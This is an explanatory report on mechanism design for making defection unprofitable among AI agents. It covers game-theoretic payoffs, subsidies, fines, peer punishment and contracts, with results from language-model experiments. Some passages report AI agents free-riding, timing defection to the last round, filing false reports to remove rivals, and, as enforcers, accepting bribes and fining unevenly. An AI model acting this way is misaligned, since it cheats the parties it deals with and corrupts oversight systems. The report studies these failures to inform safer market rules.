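# Mechanism design to make defection unprofitable among interacting AI agents

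## How a social dilemma works and what it takes to change it

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules will lead self-interested participants to an outcome the designer wants. A new application is AI agents, which are programs that act for an owner with little supervision and now usually run on a large language model. Agents with different owners trade, share resources and divide work. Each can often gain by cheating the others, yet all end up worse off if everyone does. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. Defection is the action that raises an agent's own payoff at the group's expense, and cooperation is the opposite.

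Markets where this matters already exist. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace in which AI agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of the economy in which agents transact faster than people can directly oversee. So far there is little redress when a payment goes wrong. Card companies wrote their chargeback rules for one clear order between a shopper and a shop, and Visa admits in *Agentic payments from the ground up* that nobody has a settled way to reverse a bad payment when agents pay other agents in chains.

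### Two agents and four outcomes

Suppose a travel company's agent buys hotel price forecasts from a data firm's agent and sells it booking figures in return. Both deliver at the same moment. Careful work costs the agent that does it 1 unit and is worth 2 units to the agent that receives it. Careless work costs nothing and is worth nothing. Each agent starts with 1 unit. If both work carefully, each ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If both work carelessly, each keeps its 1. If only one works carefully, it ends with 0 and the other ends with 3.

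This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas. The travel agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Data agent cooperates | Data agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Travel agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Travel agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the data agent cooperates, the travel agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the data agent defects, the travel agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The travel agent does better by defecting in either case, so it doesn't need to predict its partner's choice. An action that is best whatever the others do is called a dominant action. The table is symmetric, so defection is dominant for the data agent too. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

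Welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs, is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that switches from cooperation to defection raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

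Most games have no dominant actions, so game theorists usually rely on a weaker concept, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium here, since either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor are the two outcomes in which only one agent cooperates, because the cooperator can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperation on its own drops from 1 to 0. No equilibrium involves randomising, because any probability an agent puts on cooperation lowers its expected payoff.

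In an interaction with several steps, a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that a self-interested agent wouldn't carry out. Suppose the example has a second step in which each agent, after seeing the other's work, may give up 1 unit of its own payoff to destroy 2 units of the other's. If both agents plan to cooperate and to punish a partner that defected, a defector would get 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it gets by cooperating, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium. But after a defection, punishing lowers the victim's own payoff by 1 and recovers nothing, so a self-interested agent wouldn't punish, and a partner that can foresee this will defect. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats because it must be a Nash equilibrium at every point of a multi-step game, including points that play would never reach. In the extended example, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the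 one where nobody punishes and both defect.

### Dilemmas with more players, unequal roles and longer chains of reasoning

Tewolde and colleagues also test language models on three other social dilemmas, and each has a difficulty that the two-agent table leaves out.

The public goods game has many players. Each decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool; the organiser multiplies the pool and splits it evenly, whoever paid in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the payoff of one agent as

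payoff = (e − c) + α × (sum of all contributions) ÷ N

where e is the endowment, c the agent's own contribution, N the number of agents and α a multiplier between 1 and N. Each unit an agent pays in returns only α/N to it, which is less than 1. With three agents and a multiplier of 1.5, the version in *CoopEval*, a contributor gets half of its unit back and loses the other half, whatever the rest do. If all three contribute their single unit, each has 1.5, and if none does, each has 1. Retaliation is also clumsier in a group: an agent that stops contributing in order to punish a free-rider hurts the other contributors just as much.

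The trust game has unequal roles. An investor has already handed 1 dollar to a business partner and decides whether to hand over 4 more. The partner's business quadruples whatever it receives, and the partner, without seeing the investor's decision, chooses whether to split the proceeds or keep them. If the investor hands over the 4 dollars, each ends with 10 dollars when the partner splits, while the investor ends with 0 and the partner with 20 when the partner keeps everything. If the investor holds back, the investor ends with 6 dollars and the partner with 2 when the partner splits, and each ends with 4 when the partner keeps everything. Keeping is dominant for the partner. The investor has no dominant action, since investing is better if the partner splits and worse if the partner keeps, so it holds back only because it can predict that the partner will keep the proceeds.

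In the traveler's dilemma, this sort of prediction takes several steps. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a seller that undercuts to 4 earns 6. A price of 4 is never worse than 5 and sometimes better, so neither seller names 5. With 5 ruled out, 3 beats 4 in the same way, then 2 beats 3, and both sellers name 2. Each step is easy, but a seller has to trust that its rival will follow all of them.

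### The two numbers a designer has to beat

Two payoff differences keep agents from cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma: the gain from defecting on a cooperator (3 − 2 = 1) and the loss from cooperating with a defector (1 − 0 = 1). Loosely speaking, agents defect out of greed in the first case and fear in the second. The two are equal in the running example because careful work lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever its partner does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested models on a version with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. In the trust game, the investor has no greed to overcome, because holding back from a partner that shares lowers the investor's payoff by 4. A designer can therefore concentrate on the partner in that game.

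To make cooperation dominant, a rule must remove the gain from defecting both against a partner that cooperates and against one that defects. Suppose a platform fines a defector 1.5, but only if a partner that did its own work properly complains. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one too, because when both agents skimp, neither can file a valid complaint, so an agent that expects its partner to skimp will still skimp.

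Several changes to the payoffs would make defection unprofitable in the running example. An outside party can pay agents a subsidy of more than 1 for cooperating, which raises a cooperator's payoff above 3 against a cooperator and above 1 against a defector. An authority can fine every defection by more than 1, which leaves a defector with less than 2 against a cooperator and less than 0 against another defector. The agents can also sign a contract under which a defector owes more than 1 to a partner that cooperated. Defecting on a cooperator then yields less than 2, cooperating with a defector yields more than 1, and no outsider has to put in any money.

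A mediator works without payments. It is a third party that agents can let choose for them, following a publicly known plan. For example, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for the one that delegates if the other does not. An agent that delegates then gets 2 when its partner also delegates, and can never end up as the lone cooperator. The remaining way is to make each agent's choice affect its later payoffs. If the two agents will probably meet again, or if later partners can see what each has done, a defector gains 1 today and stands to lose 1 in each later round in which others respond by defecting.

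All of these are cooperation mechanisms, which are changes to the rules, payments or information of an interaction that make cooperation a rational choice without changing what the agents want. Tewolde and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a mechanism must leave agents free to act as they could before and must not add payoff from outside. This excludes the subsidy. They also name some familiar devices that fail. Non-binding talk before the game doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent loses nothing by breaking a promise to cooperate. Letting one agent commit to its action in advance fails because the other still does best by defecting. A third party that only recommends actions also fails.

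### Changing the game or changing the agent

The alternative is to change the agents and leave the monetary payoffs in the table as they are. A developer can train a model on moral decision-making, or a user can instruct it to behave considerately, so that it ranks outcomes by the other agents' payoffs as well as its own. An agent that does this is called prosocial.

Classical mechanism design differs from both approaches because its designer usually writes the game from scratch. An auctioneer, for example, decides what counts as a bid, who wins and who pays what. A designer of cooperation mechanisms starts with a game that already exists. The two agents that trade forecasts for booking figures could already skimp before any platform was involved. The designer can only add to their game, with an extra payment, another option or a record of past conduct.

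The main argument for working on the game is that a designer can have more control over the rules than over the agents' objectives. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, imagines a platform where independently deployed agents from different providers buy services from one another. The platform's designer can write its rules, but cannot make every developer train for kindness or every user ask for it. Even if most did, those who did not would profit. In the running example, a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator would in the same position, whatever the mix of partners, so owners who pick agents by results will gradually move to agents that defect. Tewolde and colleagues point to earlier work in which learning agents trained independently on one-shot dilemmas tended to end up defecting for the same reason.

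Kind agents are still useful, even given that argument. A developer that controls every agent in a system may find training simpler than building contracts and courts, and a mechanism also needs somebody to observe conduct and be able to collect what a defector owes. But the argument does imply that a platform open to anyone should not depend on goodwill. How much goodwill language models have is an empirical question, and findings so far have been unstable.

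### How far goodwill goes in language models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) examines whether models that reason at length before answering cooperate more or less than models that answer directly. The question comes from psychology, where some experiments found that people who decide quickly are more generous than people who deliberate.

Their first experiment tested only OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each and contribute either everything or nothing. Contributions double and the group splits them equally, so a contributor gets back 50 of its own 100 points. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell by roughly 60 percent, and with fifteen steps it was 33 percent. Asking the model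 to reflect on its first answer and choose again cut cooperation by 57.7 percent.

The second experiment compared ten models over 100 trials per game, using one model with built-in reasoning and one without from each of five families. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double. This is the running example with the points multiplied by 100. The counts are cooperative choices out of 100.

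| Model pair (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash-Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |
| Qwen3-30B / with extended thinking | 100 / 0 | 64 / 0 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every family, but the gap varied enormously. Claude 3.7 hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected even without built-in reasoning. The first experiment is better evidence that deliberation itself affects cooperation, because it held the model fixed. The paired models in the second may also differ in other parts of their training.

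In the third experiment, the researchers put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every proportion, for ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than its partners, at least in the early rounds, by free-riding on their contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, and in evenly mixed groups cooperation fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent. This fits the theory of social dilemmas, which predicts that defectors earn more than their partners but reduce what the group earns.

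Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the single-round games would end after one round, so some of the cooperation they counted may have been a precaution in case another round followed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar split between models with and without built-in reasoning in a fifteen-round public goods game in which agents could join an institution that allowed punishments and rewards. Llama-3.3-70B, which has no built-in reasoning, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

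Reasoning no longer seems to separate models that cooperate from models that defect. In *CoopEval*, recent models defect with or without it when no mechanism is in place. In the repeated games that Affonso ran on 25 models, the best predictor of cooperation was the company that made the model. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 percent for people in one-shot versions. Over successive generations, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent for OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent for Google's. An owner who had learned to trust one version of a partner's model would therefore know little about whether to trust the next.

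Cooperation in a repeated game can reflect both goodwill and calculation, because an agent may cooperate now to be treated well later. The last round separates the two, provided the players know it is the last. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds. De Melo and colleagues found a similar difference in twenty-round games against partners scripted to be generous, where GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude 4.6 never did. A trading partner that knows which model it faces can exploit this by timing its own defection.

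Before the last round, the newer models behaved far more alike, and their cooperation depended heavily on how the partner behaved. Across the three reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested, cooperation averaged 91 percent with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones, which cooperated only enough to keep the other side cooperating. The partners followed fixed scripts and the games were simple, so the figures may not hold for partners that adapt. But agents that respond this strongly to how a partner behaves are easier for a designer to influence than agents that always defect, because better incentives for one side can change the behaviour of both.

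## Subsidies, fines and peer punishment

Some designers have almost no power over the game. For example, a broker whose clients' agents bid at an auction house can't change the house's rules, fine a bidder or forbid a bid. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, study what such an outsider can achieve if all it can do is promise the agents money for certain outcomes, assuming the agents believe its promises.

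### What a promise to pay costs

The outsider announces what it will pay each agent at each possible outcome, observes their actions, and pays what it owes. The payments cannot be negative, so the outsider cannot fine anyone. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that no agent uses a dominated action. An action is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. A set of promises implements an outcome if it is the only outcome left after each agent discards the actions that are dominated once the promised money is counted. If the outsider owes at most k in total at that outcome, the promises are a k-implementation.

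In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow server. An agent alone on a server earns 6 if it is the fast one and 4 if it is the slow one. Sharing a server halves these payoffs to 3 and 2. The outsider wants the agents on different servers, so it promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast server and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent now does best on the fast server, whether the second chooses fast (13 against 4) or slow (6 against 2). The second does best on the slow server, whether the first chooses fast (4 against 3) or slow (12 against 6). They end up on different servers, so the outsider owes nothing.

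This works because the outcome was already a Nash equilibrium. An agent that expects the other to play its part has no reason to deviate, so the outsider needs no money at that outcome. It only has to insure each agent against the chance that the other does something else, and the insurance never falls due if both play their parts. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that an outsider can secure an outcome of a finite game at zero cost if and only if the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The cost of any outcome z is

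k(z) = sum over all agents i of [ max Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z) ]

where Uᵢ is agent i's payoff and the maximum runs over every action xᵢ it could take while the others stick to z. Each bracket is the most that an agent could gain by deviating alone. The outsider has to match that gain at z, or the agent will deviate. Its promises at other outcomes can be as large as necessary.

In the running example, each agent gains 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting from mutual cooperation, so an outsider must pay 1 + 1 = 2 to sustain it. The outsider could offer each agent 1 for cooperating if its partner also cooperates and 1.5 if its partner defects. Cooperation then earns 3 against a cooperator, the same as defection, and 1.5 against a defector, where defection earns 1. A slightly larger payment breaks the tie. The outsider could also get the travel agent to cooperate while the data agent exploits it by defecting.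 This would cost only 1, half as much as mutual cooperation, because the data agent already does best by defecting. In the trust game, the investor needs no payment, but the partner gives up 10 dollars by splitting, so the outsider pays 10 to raise welfare from 8 to 20.

Whether the subsidy of 2 is worth paying depends on who pays it. Excluding the subsidy, cooperation raises the agents' combined payoff from 2 to 4, and the agents keep both the increase and the subsidy. A platform could recover its money by charging each agent 1 to take part, which would leave each with 2, still twice what mutual defection pays. Without such a fee, the outsider pays 2 every time the agents trade.

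Promises cost the platform much less when they supplement another rule. Under the earlier rule, the platform fines a defector 1.5 when a partner that did its own work complains. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under that rule, but so is mutual defection. The platform can eliminate the mutual defection equilibrium by also promising 1.5 to any agent that cooperates with a defector. If its partner cooperates, an agent then earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If its partner defects, it earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The platform pays nothing if both agents cooperate, and if one defects, the defector's fine covers the compensation.

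The promise costs the outsider nothing only if the agents behave as predicted. In the server example, the outsider must have 10 available in case an agent triggers the payment by mistake. The agents could also collude to trigger it. If both choose the fast server, they collect 13 + 3 = 16 in total, compared with 10 when they choose different servers, so they do better by colluding if they can split the money.

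Other agents may learn from experience without reasoning about dominated actions. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that each agent has no regret, which means that over many rounds its average payoff comes close to what the best fixed strategy would have earned it. They show that no fixed total budget guarantees steering such learners to a chosen equilibrium, because they can settle into a worse one and stay there until the budget runs out. But a total budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough, so the average payment per round shrinks towards zero. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their rule for one-step games pays an agent a small bonus for playing its part in the chosen equilibrium, plus 1 more whenever another agent fails to play its own part.

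For two learners whose regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, the guaranteed bound on the average payment takes about ten million rounds to fall below a tenth of the payoff range. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to tighten their constants, and real learners may well be faster than the bound implies. The guarantee also requires the target outcome to be an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in an unmodified prisoner's dilemma, so sustaining it still requires payments of 2 a round.

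### Fines and wrong verdicts

An authority that can collect money from agents doesn't have to buy cooperation. It can fine defection instead, and if the threat works it rarely has to carry it out. What it needs is evidence. Let g be the gain from defecting, p the chance that the authority catches a defector, q the chance that it wrongly finds a cooperator guilty, and F the fine. A defector gains g and expects to pay pF. A cooperator gains nothing extra and expects to pay qF. Cooperation is at least as good as defection when

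g − pF ≤ −qF, or equivalently (p − q)F ≥ g.

A fine deters defection only to the extent that an agent is more likely to pay it after defecting than after cooperating. In the running example, g is 1 whatever the partner does, so the smallest fine that deters defection is 1/(p − q). The last column of the table below shows how much of its payoff of 2 a cooperator can expect to keep when its partner also cooperates.

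| p | q | Smallest fine | Expected fine on an honest agent | Honest agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 1.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 11.11 | 0.11 | 1.89 |

The expected cost to an honest agent is qg/(p − q), which depends on the ratio of p to q, not on their absolute sizes. An authority that catches one defector in ten but almost never convicts the innocent is cheaper for honest agents than one that catches eight in ten and convicts one innocent agent in ten. If p is less than twice q, honest agents in this example lose more to fines than they gain from cooperation, so they would be better off in a market where everyone defects. A platform with many members can reduce this loss by sharing out the fines it collects, though each honest agent still risks being fined wrongly.

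Low detection rates also require large fines, which the authority must be able to collect. At p = 0.1, an agent would need to leave a deposit of more than 11 units to enter a trade in which defection gains it 1. Without that deposit, it could abandon its account instead of paying the fine. An agent that faces a fine has a reason to conceal its defection, which lowers p further. The same arithmetic applies to regulators that fine price-fixing.

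The evidence often has to come from other agents, since they see one another's conduct and the platform may not. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when a report can remove a competitor. They simulated marketing agents on a social network, rival chatbot services, and fishing companies that share a lake, with equal numbers of good and bad agents. Some bad agents were models that the researchers had trained on unrelated harmful material, such as wrong medical advice. Others were told to win at all costs, in some versions by abusing the reporting system.

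Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the condition above, this means p was close to q, so no penalty could have deterred much defection. When bad agents were explicitly instructed to use reports as a weapon, the rule did worse than random removal in all three simulations. A harsher penalty only does more harm in that situation. In the fishing simulation, the badly trained agents reported accurately, probably because a rival that overfishes leaves less for everyone.

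Having a small language model check each report before any agent was removed improved results in all 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. Removing agents whose reports were rejected worked very well against heavy abusers, but also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. The most dependable rule weighted each report by the reporter's record. An agent with v confirmed reports and f false ones has a credibility of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), so a newcomer starts at two thirds. With this formula alone, an agent can mix true and false reports and keep most of its credibility, since ten of each leave it at 0.52. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report count more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the same agent falls to 0.07. This version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

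### Planners that learn what to pay

A designer who doesn't know the agents' payoffs, or how they will react, can let a program find the payments by trial and error. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) did this in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*. Two simple learners play a game repeatedly, each with a single adjustable number that sets its probability of cooperating. After each round, a planning agent gives either player a reward or a punishment of up to 3 units. The planning agent tries to maximise the sum of the players' payoffs from the game itself.

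Ordinary trial-and-error learning doesn't work well for the planner, because its payments don't enter that sum directly. They matter only through their effect on what the players learn. So the planner looks one step ahead. It works out how each player is about to adjust its probability of cooperating, and changes its payment rule in proportion to

sum over players of [ effect of the payment rule on the player's next adjustment × effect of that adjustment on welfare ].

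Baumann and colleagues tried this on three games in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. In their prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 4 against a cooperator, who gets 0. In Chicken, the defector earns 3.5 and the cooperator 2, so agents defect out of greed but not fear. In Stag Hunt, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator 0, so fear is the only reason to defect. The players began with a 25 percent chance of cooperating. The table gives the average probability that both cooperated after 4,000 rounds, except in the row where the planner stops, which gives it after 4,000 more.

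| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner active | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner stops | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner can only move payoff between players | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner estimates effects from observed play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Cooperation lasted without the planner only in Stag Hunt, the only one of the three games where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. This agrees with Monderer and Tennenholtz's result. But while the planner was active, its payments also faded towards zero in the prisoner's dilemma, where an outsider that can only pay would owe money in every round. The planner's payments could fade because it can also punish. It first rewarded cooperation, which cost little because cooperation was rare. Once the players mostly cooperated, it switched to punishing defection,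 which had become rare.

The bottom row matters most for agents with different owners, because the planner's best results relied on exact knowledge of the players' payoffs and learning. When it had to estimate these, it got less cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and handed out about four times as much per round (3.31 units instead of 0.77). Baumann and colleagues suggest inferring each player's internal settings from its actions, but note that agents may have reasons to hide those settings.

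Later work focuses on this lack of knowledge. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), the planner doesn't know what each action costs an agent, so every payment it offers must both steer the agent and reveal something about the agent's costs. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends the problem to several agents whose actions change a shared situation over time. The planner sets new incentives at the start of each "season", using noisy records of earlier seasons. With a learning planner, unlike with a fixed rule, an agent that knows its present behaviour determines its future payments can gain by acting as if cooperation cost it more than it does.

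### Punishment by peers

Where no authority exists, agents may have to punish one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, in which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared models with and without built-in reasoning, shows why peer punishment is hard to sustain. Seven copies of one model play a public goods game. Each round, every agent picks one of two institutions and decides how much of 20 tokens to put into its common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6. In the sanctioning institution, members then get 20 more tokens to keep or spend on each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target. The other institution has no rewards or punishments.

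Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning institution, six contribute everything and one contributes nothing. The free-rider keeps 20 tokens but forgoes the 4.6 its contribution would have returned to it, so it gains 15.4. If each of the other six spends 1 token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If only five do, it loses 15 and still comes out 0.4 ahead.

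Each member would rather someone else spent the token needed to punish a free-rider. Each contributed token returns 0.23 to each member, so a punisher recovers its token only if the free-rider responds by contributing at least 4.4 more tokens in later rounds. Members that did not punish get the same benefit without spending a token, which economists call second-order free-riding. In the last round even the punisher has nothing to gain, so the threat of punishment is not credible among self-interested agents.

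Before any punishment, payoffs per round in this game would be 52 if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006) on which the game is based, nearly all participants eventually moved to the sanctioning institution, and they punished more often than they rewarded, but the language models behaved differently.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
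|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
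| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The first four models in the table, which have no built-in reasoning, each contributed more than any of the reasoning models. GPT-4o earned the most although it never punished. The high-reasoning version of o3-mini contributed nearly as much but earned less than a group in which nobody contributes, because each punishment destroys 1 of the punisher's tokens and 3 of the target's. The figures for this version of o3-mini and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

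These results do not establish that sanctions caused the first group's cooperation. Its models punished very little, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may have been willing to contribute anyway. Agents also chose their own institution, so a model inclined to cooperate could both join the sanctioning institution and contribute more. Isolating the effect of punishment requires running the same game with and without it.

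Three 2026 studies made that comparison, and two found that punishment doesn't help. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran small open-weight models in groups of four for ten rounds. Adding the option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished.

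Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that punishment slightly lowered contributions at all six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens out of 20. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2. The models' contributions fell partly because three of the mid-sized models punished high contributors more than low ones (in the terms used for fines, q was larger than p). Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, punished mainly low contributors, and its contributions still fell slightly.

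*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports the opposite. Agents used punishment in every run, and final contributions were always higher with it than without. In one run, the contribution rate without punishment fell from 46 percent to zero over five rounds. With punishment, it rose from 49 to 56 percent and stayed there even though nobody punished again after the start, as expected if the threat of punishment was credible. The results from small, mostly older models don't show that frontier agents would also waste their punishments, but they do show that the option to punish is not enough, because agents also have to pick the right targets and the targets have to respond.

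Agents don't seem to favour peer punishment when they write the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated over rules for three environments in 30 runs and never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They proposed many penalties, but left an overseer or the simulation to impose them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) found that preventing violations worked better than punishing them, as an earlier marketplace experiment had.

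### Giving one agent the power to fine

An appointed enforcer that loses nothing by imposing a fine has no reason to wait for others to do it, but members can bribe it. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports on 4,320 five-player public goods games in which one player was a leader with a budget of fines. Each player received 10 points a round for 15 rounds. In some games, members could offer the leader private payments, and the leader could accept a payment and still fine the member who made it.

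The games used two recent models, which failed in different ways. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders told only to maximise their own payoff fined free-riders an average of 7.7 points if they had offered no payment and 1.8 if they had. Withholding all 10 points gained a member between 3 and 7, depending on the version of the game, so only the higher fine was enough to deter it. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first still favoured members that paid, fining them 0.7 points instead of 2.3, but both fines were too low to deter free-riding. Free-riders whose offers had spared them a fine usually did the same again in the next round.

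Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely tried to bribe the leader. But when leaders were instructed to maximise their own payoff and private payments were possible, average fines rose by 26 percent and welfare fell by 11.5 percent. Fines in this game destroy points, so even an honest leader can use up the gains from cooperation by fining too much.

Baltaji and Varshney then disclosed each member's contributions, its offers to the leader, and the leader's response. Disclosure increased the harm done by a player scripted to contribute nothing and offer the leader 1 point a round. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, that player's presence reduced welfare by 15 to 19 percent without disclosure and by 20 to 26 percent with it. Disclosure also at least doubled the payments that members offered under two of the three sets of leader instructions. Members could see that the free-rider was paying the leader instead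 of contributing, but they had no power to replace the leader, and some seem to have copied the free-rider.

### Who pays, who watches and who must be trusted

| | Who pays | What someone must observe | Whom the agents must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | The outsider, each time agents cooperate, unless cooperation is already an equilibrium | Each agent's action | The outsider, to pay what it promised |
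| Fine | Defectors, and cooperators that the authority wrongly convicts | Evidence that separates defectors from cooperators | The authority, to judge correctly and refuse bribes |
| Peer punishment | The punisher and its target | Each member's conduct, by the other members | Enough other members, to punish and to choose the right targets |

Subsidies require evidence as accurate as fines do. If an outsider pays S to every agent it judges to have cooperated, with the same error rates as before, a cooperator receives the money with probability 1 − q and a defector with probability 1 − p. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when (p − q)S ≥ g, which is the condition for fines with S in place of F. With subsidies, however, a cooperator wrongly judged to have defected loses a bonus instead of paying a penalty, and the outsider wastes money on defectors it fails to catch.

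The main objection to subsidies is their cost, which can exceed what cooperation produces. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' seven-agent game, an outsider would have to pay each agent 15.4 tokens a round to make it contribute fully, or 108 tokens in total for an extra 84 tokens of output. A believable threat from each member to spend one token punishing any free-rider would also produce full contribution, and would cost nothing while everyone contributed. But the experiments give little reason to expect language models to make such a threat believable. A platform that holds deposits and has reliable evidence can make the threat itself. If a platform can't collect from the agents, because they are anonymous or can leave at will, subsidies may be the only payments it can use.

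## Contracts that transfer payoffs between agents

Subsidies and fines require an outsider to pay or collect money. Under a contract, the agents pay one another amounts that depend on what each of them does. In the running example, cooperation becomes dominant if a defector owes more than 1 to a partner that cooperated. With a transfer of 1.5, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Data agent cooperates | Data agent defects |
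|---|---|---|
| **Travel agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Travel agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

An agent now loses 0.5 by defecting, whatever its partner does. The contract removes both greed and fear because the defector pays the agent it harmed. A platform needed two rules to produce the same payoffs, with a fine of 1.5 for the defector and a promised payment of 1.5 to its victim.

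Both agents have a reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it, and neither ever pays the 1.5. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, signing can't leave an agent worse off, because if its partner refuses, they play the original game either way. If they decide at the same time, there is still a bad equilibrium in which neither signs, since one signature alone changes nothing. Taking turns removes this equilibrium, because once the travel agent has signed, the data agent gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing, so it signs too.

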